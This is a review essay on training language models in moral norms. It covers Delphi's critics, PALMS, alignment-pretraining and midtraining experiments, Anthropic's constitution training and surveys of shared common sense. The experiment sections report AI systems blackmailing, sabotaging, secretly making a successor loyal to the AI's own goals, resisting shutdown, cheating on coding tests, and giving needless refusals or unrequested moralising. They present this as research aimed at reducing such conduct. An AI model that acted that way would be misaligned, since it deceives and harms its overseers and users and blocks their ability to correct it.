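Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not solve the problem, and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". They object mainly to averaging moral judgments. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral judgments can't be checked in the same way. A model trained on majority opinion in parts of Europe could learn to approve of discrimination against Roma, and that approval would be scored as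 accurate.

They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. A survey can show that opinion is divided, whereas Delphi answers "It's bad", which tells the user how to regard the act. Diverse and conflicting judgments are useful for describing a population, but a model that must give one verdict can't reflect them all. If the verdict does harm, no one is clearly accountable, because the workers whose opinions went into it don't know about it and can't correct it.

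Other objections concern the data. Delphi rates drinking soy milk as bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice rather than a moral judgment. It also gives the same answer, "you shouldn't", for a Mormon who wants coffee and a pregnant woman who does. A short text can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger may be the weapon or may belong to the victim. Even a clear text leaves out much of a situation. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when acting in virtual reality than when reading a description.

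Jiang and colleagues respond to several of these points in their 2025 account of Delphi. They say that releasing the Norm Bank does not mean endorsing its judgments, and they describe the workers as mainly educated, white and American. They defend learning from examples partly on the grounds that it leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing down principles would. They also cite psychologists who find no coherent distinction between moral rules and social conventions. That would justify mixing the two, but not including the soy milk example, because an allergy is neither a moral rule nor a social convention.

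Delphi's developers largely agree with their critics about prejudice. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find moral principles by studying many people's judgments of particular cases, and later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. The targeted training on identity questions is one attempt at such correction. Another is a hybrid system that breaks a question into parts, judges the parts using both Delphi and fixed rules such as a ban on killing, and looks for the overall answer that best fits those judgments. This system is less likely to label genocide acceptable when a phrase like "for the greater good" is added.

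These fixes address prejudice better than they address the objection to giving moral verdicts. A model that answered "most of the American workers we asked would call this bad" would be describing opinion rather than giving a verdict. Delphi's answers don't include what share of people agree or who those people are, although Social Chemistry's workers had estimated that share for each rule.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* partly defends learning from crowds. It attributes Delphi's odd answers to a failure to pick out what matters in a prompt, which doesn't count against the method itself. If ordinary people judge easy cases reliably, a model could learn from their judgments much as image-recognition systems learn from people's labels. This is a reasonable defence of a dataset like ETHICS, but it doesn't help with the mother-in-law case, which isn't easy, and people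 would disagree about it.

### Training that reaches conduct

A model that can label an act as wrong may still do it, as the blackmail experiments showed. Researchers have tried to change how models behave by connecting the system that acts to another that judges whether actions are wrong, or by training models on examples of good replies.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) takes the former approach. It labels actions in 25 text adventure games as moral or immoral, then uses a language model with some knowledge of ethics to steer a game-playing agent. The agent behaved more morally without playing worse. This result is more direct evidence about conduct than a score on ETHICS, because the agent had to choose actions in games that can reward immoral ones.

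Jiang and colleagues used Delphi in a similar way with a program that writes short stories. The program generated several candidate sentences, and the system chose the one that Delphi rated most morally positive. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for their social and moral qualities than stories from the strongest alternatives, with no loss of language quality. The story generator had learned nothing about morality, so it would write as before if a developer removed Delphi. With Delphi in place, any mistake in its judgments could affect the story.

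In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), OpenAI researchers chose a set of values, had people write example answers that expressed them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on this small collection. They compared the result with baseline and control models, and the evaluation produced toxicity scores. According to *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), the aim was to improve GPT-3's performance in American English by the standards of US and international human rights law. The process needed a lot of human labour.

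The control models matter because style alone can change a toxicity score. PALMS's guidelines for "encyclopedic" answers forbid the first person, personal anecdotes, feelings and contractions. A model trained on text like this will probably sound less toxic whatever values the text expresses. To attribute a lower score to the values, researchers have to compare the model with one trained on text in the same style about something else. Even then, a lower toxicity score is evidence that the model avoids harm, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow its user's intentions in a new situation.

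Delphi learns to return a verdict, whereas PALMS trained GPT-3 on complete answers written the way its developers wanted it to write. The PALMS approach is closer to how developers now train assistants, and it fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that example answers shift a model's stances early in training. It also gives a few writers and evaluators great influence, so *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* stresses that developers should consider whose values and experience those people bring.

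*ProsocialDialog* (2022) applies rules of thumb to conversation. It aims to train chatbots to respond to rude, unethical or dangerous remarks by identifying which social rule applies and guiding the speaker towards it with constructive feedback. If a user says she will change the locks while her mother-in-law is in hospital, Delphi might answer "It's wrong". A prosocial reply would point out that her mother-in-law would have nowhere to go, and suggest talking to her before she is discharged.

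The researchers also expected a trained chatbot to adjust its feedback when given a new rule, since rules differ across cultures and change over time. A developer could then supply each country's norms about ageing parents without training a separate model for each country. But, as Herd argued, a capable model may ignore a rule in the prompt more easily than one it learned in training.

A more recent collection, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), pairs stories about behaviour with pictures. It includes only recent stories, chosen so that the norms would match those of present-day society. This partly addresses Talat and colleagues' point that moral views change, although the corpus will also become outdated.

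### What still applies to current models

The scores from these projects are weak evidence about current models. BERT and T5 had far less knowledge of the world than current assistants, and even GPT-4, with no special training, agreed with the Norm Bank's workers on about four judgments in five. Some of the remaining disagreement arose because GPT-4 was unfamiliar with the workers' way of answering. Training a current model on another million examples of basic norms, such as that theft is wrong, would probably teach it very little.

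Delphi's results suggest that the effort would be better spent writing examples for situations a model handles badly. The team reduced Delphi's bias by finding questions it got wrong and collecting judgments on those, and a developer could do the same with a current assistant. The hard part would be finding these situations, because an assistant that already answers ordinary moral questions well will fail mostly on unusual ones.

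If a dataset records only that an act is rude, a larger model will learn that judgment more accurately but still won't learn whose opinion it is. Developers could keep the workers' backgrounds and the level of agreement with each judgment. This information is easy to record during collection and difficult to reconstruct later. How widely people share these judgments is a separate question.

Talat and colleagues' objection to automated verdicts now applies more to ordinary assistants than to research demonstrations, because people ask assistants for moral advice every day. An assistant can do more than Delphi could to explain a disagreement or ask about the circumstances, but training on short verdicts doesn't teach it to do either.

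### Signs that the training has failed

A developer who adds moral norms to a model's training data should test the model's behavior separately from its answers. For example, the developer could ask the model whether it is acceptable to read a relative's private email, then give it access to a family's accounts and a task that would be easier if it read the mother-in-law's messages. If the model answers that this is unacceptable but reads the messages anyway, the training has taught it to judge the act correctly without changing its behavior.

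Developers can also test a model by changing the wording or details of a case. The verdict should stay the same when a name changes or "in secret" becomes "if others don't see it", but it should change when the bear is threatening a child. They need both kinds of test, since a model that gave the same verdict on everything would pass the first kind. They should also write new wordings after training, because a model can learn just the variations it was trained on.

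The training can also make a model preachy. The Norm Bank has judgments on many kinds of everyday matters, so a model trained on it may learn to pass moral judgment on every remark. A user who complains that her mother-in-law leaves dishes in the sink probably doesn't want to hear that it is good to care for the elderly. Raters could compare the model's replies to harmless requests before and after the training, and count how often it gives unrequested moral advice.

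Needless refusals are easier to count. Developers can write pairs of requests that use nearly the same words, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their scenarios, but make only one request harmful. For example, a user might ask for help getting her mother-in-law out of the house for an afternoon, either to change the locks or to set up a surprise party. A model that refuses to help with the party is probably reacting to the request's wording rather than its purpose.

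## Adding documents about good conduct to pretraining and midtraining

A document can describe a whole case, including what an assistant knew, what options it had and why it chose one of them. This gives the model an example of what to do, which a label such as "it's rude" doesn't. Developers can also add documents early in training, while the model is still learning to predict text. In 2026, several groups tested whether such documents make the finished assistant behave better, and got mixed results.

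Much of the web text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or resist shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worried that a model trained on this text might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI, and then produce it when its prompt identifies it as an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The effect might also work in reverse, so that text about well-behaved AI would make a model behave better.

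### Four models with different text about AI

The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

The baseline model's training text included whatever the web contained about AI. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including any document that named OpenAI or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The other two models were trained on all the web text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. The AI behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

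For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team based 2,671 of the questions on essays, blogs and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents were written as news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts or film plots, and they explained why the AI had avoided the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

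Before any post-training, the baseline model chose the misaligned option on 45% of the questions with matching documents, and the model trained with good examples chose it on 9%. On the textbook questions, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Filtering alone lowered the two rates to 31% and 22%, so adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think this is because the filtered model had seen almost nothing about high-stakes decisions, whereas the good examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The bad examples raised the rate to 51% on the matched questions and left it at 40% on the textbook ones.

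All four models then went through the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the misaligned option on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The safety examples in this post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the test was about deception, power and shutdown. Post-training aimed at those risks might have narrowed the gap.

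### How far the result goes

The test favours the documents because the good examples total about 5.5 billion tokens for 2,671 questions, or roughly two million tokens per question. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but they cover the same risks in the same format, and the same model wrote them.

The questions are also easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when the prompt asked it to be helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions measure obvious misalignment. But a model that recognises the right option in a question may not take it when it has tools and a task to finish, as the blackmail experiments showed. The small models in this study couldn't do tasks complex enough to test this.

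Other training can also lower the score. With the same prompt, Olmo 2, a model of similar size that never saw these documents, chose the misaligned option on 8% of the matched questions. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Olmo 2 had different training and is considerably more capable, but it suggests that the baseline's 34% is easy to improve on. The team trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, so they could not measure how much the rates would vary by chance.

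The documents in the experiment described AI systems deciding whether to deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. None was about everyday obligations such as caring for a parent, and language models wrote all of them. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of value-laden text can change a model's choices, but it didn't test whether common sense or more diverse authors would do the same. To find out, researchers could replace the documents with an equal amount of text on everyday norms, or with text by people from many countries, and ask the model the same questions.

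The team also tried some text less directly related to the test. One version of midtraining included 5,219 stories based on public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved test scores much less than the targeted documents did, although they contained more tokens. Many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and a model this small may not be able to apply a lesson from an ordinary friendship to a decision about its own shutdown. The result fits Herd's argument that everyday examples may not help with rare, high-stakes decisions.

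### How much text, and when

Adding documents throughout pretraining requires training a new model from scratch. Tice and colleagues therefore also tried adding the good examples only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage at the end. The rates below are for the questions with matching documents.

| When the team added the good examples | Tokens of good examples | Share of that stage | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training, no prompt | After post-training, with the prompt for good conduct |
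|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| At the very end | 0.5 billion | 50% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding documents only in midtraining used one-eleventh as much synthetic text as adding them throughout, or about 0.09% of all the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. With the prompt for good conduct, it lowered the final rate by 19.7 points, about 81% of the 24.2-point reduction from adding documents throughout. Without the prompt, it lowered the rate by 10.7 points, about half of the 21.7-point reduction from adding them throughout. The team's conclusion that midtraining provides most of the benefit therefore depends on the prompt.

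The two late versions had the same amount of synthetic text, so quantity can't explain why the version that added it at the very end did better. The reason may be that the documents came last, or that they made up half of the text in that stage. Post-training then undid part of the gain, raising the rate without a prompt from 1% to 15%. The late method is still cheap. The team paid $500 for about a billion synthetic tokens, so half a billion would cost about $250, while training one model from scratch cost about $35,000.

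Adding the documents reduced capability somewhat. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the team added documents throughout, and to 0.47 for each of the late versions. Some individual scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the model with documents throughout scored 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the baseline. The team ran each version only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

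In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) varied when text about values was added to training while keeping the amount constant. They wrote a constitution and had a language model use it to comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The comments were in the first person, averaged 53 tokens and increased the training text by 0.55%. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was benign, so that the trained model wouldn't learn to express values only when something was wrong. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments spread throughout its 500 billion training tokens, and another with the same comments only in midtraining.

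The researchers then gave both models moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model with comments from the start chose the risky option less often than a model without any comments, while the model with comments only in midtraining did no better than the model without any. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger models. Comments in midtraining worked at least as well as comments from the start for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules.

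Minder and colleagues conclude that developers should shape values early, while Tice and colleagues recommend late training because it is efficient. Their results conflict less than their recommendations, since among Tice and colleagues' models with unfiltered web text, the one trained on the documents throughout also had the lowest rate after post-training, though the one that saw them only at the end had a rate almost as low. Adding documents late may be enough to change decisions that closely resemble those in the documents, while adding them earlier may matter more for unfamiliar decisions. But Minder and colleagues compared only two model sizes, both small, so nobody knows whether the advantage of starting early would keep growing in larger models.

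### Better results from bad examples

Oddly, Tice and colleagues also found that before post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout chose the misaligned option more often than the baseline, but after post-training it chose that option less often. With the prompt for good conduct, the post-trained model chose it on 21% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the baseline.

The team's explanation draws on earlier research suggesting that a model that sees many examples of bad behaviour early in training represents that behaviour more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to target. For example, a model that already distinguishes deceptive AIs from honest ones may learn from a few corrections to avoid deception in general.

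This can't be the whole explanation. When the team added the bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end, the models finished at 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline. In the model with bad examples throughout, the rate dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any corrections were added and while bad examples still made up the same share of the text. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup and have no good explanation for the drop. It would be reckless for a developer to add bad examples based on a single run.

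### OpenAI's partial replication

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, another trained on as many tokens of the bad ones, and a third skipped this step. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, largely by reinforcement learning. It left out safety training because that could have hidden the documents' effect.

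On the original two-option questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also did much better overall.

The pattern disappeared in tests that were less similar to the documents. OpenAI ran seven tests in a chat format, on topics such as deception and removing safety checks. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly on five. The good-example model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad-example model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained without the extra documents. When the models acted as agents, in tests that included impossible coding problems to check whether they would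 cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI safety more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. It also warns that models trained on either set might only have become better at recognising tests, which it didn't check. On this evidence, the documents mainly taught models to answer questions similar to those the documents were based on. But OpenAI used less text than Tice and colleagues and added it only after pretraining, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from including documents throughout pretraining.

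### Compassion for animals

Most people agree that an AI shouldn't secretly sabotage its developers. They disagree much more about whether it should give weight to animal welfare, the value Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instill in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. The researchers chose this value partly because existing safety training barely covers it and so would interfere less with the experiment.

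They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents present attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions do, and empathy for other species as something well-trained AI assistants develop on their own. The documents never tell the model it ought to care about animals. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers.

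The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. A language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests ways to reduce harm. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on questions and answers.

This difference is large, but the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, partly because instruction training usually counts only the assistant's replies, which were short. The contents of the two datasets also differed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say they compared two complete ways of training, so the difference can't establish that the document format itself is better.

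Most of the advantage also disappeared with further training. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The second model had gained about 11 points since its training on animals, without any new text about them. ANIMA probably measures general skill at answering questions to some extent, which makes it harder to tell how much of either model's compassion survived.

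Tice and colleagues' documents, by contrast, still had an effect after training on millions of ordinary examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest the order of training may matter, since they added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant. They also used far less text than Tice and colleagues and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

A separate comparison gives better evidence that the subject of the documents matters. A model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, while one trained in the same way on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards people on a 15-question test, although its documents never mentioned people. Scores on tests of power-seeking, accepting correction and resisting jailbreaks did not change significantly.

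Whether this improves alignment depends on whose values count. Answers earn credit on ANIMA for raising large harms to animals even when the user hasn't asked about welfare. Some people who ask for a chicken recipe may find that preachy, and others may think a good assistant should mention it. The method works for either side of such a disagreement, since a similar template could produce reports that helpful AI systems naturally favour caring for ageing parents at home, or a couple's privacy. The animal documents also attribute their claims to institutions that a program picked at random from a list, so Herd's worry about teaching a model through lies applies to them too.

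### Training on a written constitution

A developer can also write down the conduct it wants and the reasons for it, instead of inventing research. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does this for the company's general-access models. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the 20,000-word document guides both example answers and reinforcement learning. The experiments here used constitutions written by researchers and companies, though members of the public can write them too.

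Anthropic also trains Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company was trying to stop the blackmail it had found in its 2025 tests. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model was managing a company's email, it acted as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

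The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that resembled those in the tests and showed the assistant turning down an unethical option. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such conversations, it fell to about 1%.

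Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. For example, the user might want her mother-in-law to sign a care agreement without reading it, and the assistant would explain why that is wrong and suggest how to discuss the agreement with her. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

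These results help explain the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had led Herd to concede that training on high-stakes scenes could backfire. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained that model on scenes resembling the blackmail test. The model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike those scenes it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

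In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with stories about AI characters who behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly or setting reasonable limits, and explained its reasons, but none were about blackmail. They seem to have worked better than the stories Tice and colleagues tried, perhaps because Anthropic used more capable models or because its stories explain the character's decisions. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

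The team also turned the documents into questions and answers, and compared the two formats. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution's contents better and were less likely to make things up about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. This advantage is more limited than one might expect from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's scores. Documents seem to be good for teaching a model what its developers want, while conversations are still useful for teaching it how to respond.

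A model can also know the constitution without adopting it. After training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's models had been trained on mathematics and coding. Anthropic designed most of the tests and ran them on its own models, so outside replication would be valuable.

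### Reasons and examples together

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how documents can determine what a model later learns from example answers. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

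The same thing could happen with everyday norms. If an assistant's example answers always help users say no to relatives who live with them, the model could learn either to respect privacy or to take the user's side, because the examples fit both lessons. Only the first lesson would lead it to respond well to a user who wants to read her mother-in-law's letters.

Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce misconduct such as blackmail. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and trained two Qwen models on documents explaining it, then on example conversations. The average rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rates nearly as much. However, one model got almost the same result without the documents when it was trained on many more examples that included step-by-step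 reasoning.

This may partly explain OpenAI's disappointing result, since its models weren't trained on example conversations about good conduct after the documents. Minder and colleagues likewise found that their comments helped less when post-training didn't match the character in them. But Kutasov and colleagues got some benefit from documents followed only by generic conversations, so matching examples are not always necessary.

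Explaining rules also helped models apply them. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five rules with two longer versions, one that added the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. With only the five rules, one of the Qwen models reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%.

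The specification on self-preservation also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, to encourage the model to accept that it may be replaced. Sania recommends this kind of borrowing from a wider range of traditions. But Li and colleagues report only the effect of the whole specification, so their results don't show how much the Buddhist passages helped, if at all. They could test this by replacing those passages with equally long explanations from another tradition.

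Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Broad improvement may therefore not require documents about good conduct, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

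### When later training is harmful

Good documents offer little protection if later training data is bad. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model that learns to give dangerous medical advice may also recommend crime or praise dictatorship.

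Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents prevented this by fine-tuning all four models on innocent questions with subtly harmful answers, using separate sets on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned after each set, and no version of pretraining consistently did better than the others. After the finance set, the model trained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

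Fine-tuning on harmless data was much less of a problem. After training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models made misaligned choices about as often as before. A developer who has added documents about good conduct could probably then teach the model programming, but would still have to check new data for harmful answers.

A model may also learn to cheat if cheating earns a high reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents and stories would prevent this, and say that developers need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution too.

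## Deciding whose common sense and whose values count

Every method described so far starts with somebody's choice of values. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals, and 137 crowdworkers supplied most of the judgments behind Delphi. A developer who wanted to avoid choosing could try to teach a model only what nearly everyone accepts. Whether this would work depends on how much people agree on.

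### How common common sense is

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, computational social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure this in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They used 4,407 short statements from sources such as news reports, political campaign emails, aphorisms and databases built for AI. Some are as plain as "A ball is round", while others concern politics or morals, such as whether everyone should have healthcare without worrying about debt. The researchers recruited 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read 50 random statements and answered whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

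*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) combines two scores. A person's *consensus* is how often their own answer matches the majority's, and their *awareness* is how often they correctly predict the majority's answer. Their overall score, called *commonsensicality*, is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). Someone who agrees with the majority on 80% of statements and correctly predicts the majority's answer on 90% scores about 85%.

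Statements get a score too. If *d* is the share of people who agree with a statement and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority's answer, then:

score = √(2 × |*d* − 0.5| × *a*)

The first part, consensus, is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree, so its consensus is 73%, its awareness 95% and its score 83%. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is 14%, and it could not score above 38% even if everyone had predicted the result. The formula measures whether people share a verdict, so a statement that everybody rejects can also score 100%.

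On average, factual statements scored about nine points higher than opinions. People also agreed more about the physical world than about social life, and more about literal statements than about figures of speech. This is unhelpful for a developer looking for uncontroversial values, because people agree most about subjects like balls and showers, where a model needs the least moral guidance.

Whiting and Watts also measured how much common sense a whole group shares. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from the laboratory Watts directs, they looked for groups of people who all agree on the same set of claims. They call this *pq common sense*, meaning that a fraction *p* of people share a fraction *q* of the claims. Most of the groups they found were small or agreed on only a few claims.

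This result probably understates how much people have in common. A single disagreement disqualifies a whole set of claims, so even a careless answer counts against shared belief. Each person also rated only about 1% of the statements, and a statistical model predicted the rest of their answers.

CSSLab reports that demographic groups, including those defined by race or political leaning, differed little in what they considered common sense. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense may be unique. But the score averages over a random mixture of statements, many of them trivial, so two groups could disagree sharply about in-laws or immigration and still have similar scores. Similar scores therefore don't show how well demographics predict people's values on such subjects.

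### How models compare with people

Nguyen and colleagues asked the same two questions of 35 language models, from small open models to GPT-4 and GPT-5. To compare a model with a person, they scored both on the 50 statements the person had rated. Twenty-five of the models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of them.

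Within a family of models, scores were about 8.6 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in size. But Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, did about as well as one version of GPT-4. The scores did not correlate significantly with how often users preferred a model's answers on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies. Users may care about other things, such as whether the answer is useful.

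Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether models could reproduce the spread of opinion. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, then calculated each statement's score in that population. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. When they split the people into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60. They take this as evidence that people differ a great deal, but each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement, so chance must account for some of the mismatch.

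Many models answered with probabilities near 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happens because post-training rewards a single best answer. If 60% of people agree with a statement and the model is almost certain to say yes, its answer matches the majority and would get full credit on a test that marks answers right or wrong, but it fails to represent the other 40%.

Models did far better at predicting etiquette in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, giving combinations such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate each was from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 people's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and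 Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of them.

The two studies gave the models different tasks. Strimling and colleagues told the models to predict the average rating, while people gave their own ratings. They defend the comparison by arguing that judging what is appropriate partly means estimating what others think. But a person who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may know that most passengers would mind, and the study counts that person's rating as an error. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people and models answered the same questions, and half the score depended on the model's own view.

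The models in the etiquette study also made similar mistakes to one another. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, and Claude and Gemini also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, whereas the models' ratings reflected someone reading a novel. Because the models tend to err in the same direction, averaging their ratings would not remove these errors.

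### Agreement between countries

Both studies used people in the United States almost exclusively, so they can't show how common sense varies between countries. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations, including arguing at a funeral and flirting in a library. People rated how appropriate each behaviour was, and others said whether the main objection to it would be that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless.

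The researchers also asked participants to choose between conflicting moral concerns, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to their own family. Some societies gave more weight to care and liberty, and others to loyalty, authority and purity. Those that gave more weight to care and liberty were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that had bad consequences for others in a particular situation.

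A developer therefore can't adapt a model to another country just by making it stricter or more relaxed. A model trained on norms from a society that prizes liberty could be too tolerant of cursing for users elsewhere, and too strict about making noise in the wrong place. But people's objections to each behaviour followed a similar pattern in both groups of societies. A model could learn from one country's data what is likely to bother people, then learn from local data how much it bothers them.

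Norms also change over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey of 26 of the same societies from about twenty years earlier. Norms had generally become more permissive, but less permissive of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The participants had an average age of 27, and at least 55% were students. Older people might have answered differently, and they have a stake in questions about who looks after ageing parents.

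### When prejudice passes for common sense

A widely shared belief can still be unfair. In work that the University of Southern California publicised in 2022, Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues looked for bias in two databases that developers use to give AI systems common sense. They classed 3.4% of the statements they examined in ConceptNet as biased, and 38.6% of those in GenericsKB. ConceptNet also supplied 581 of the statements that Whiting and Watts used.

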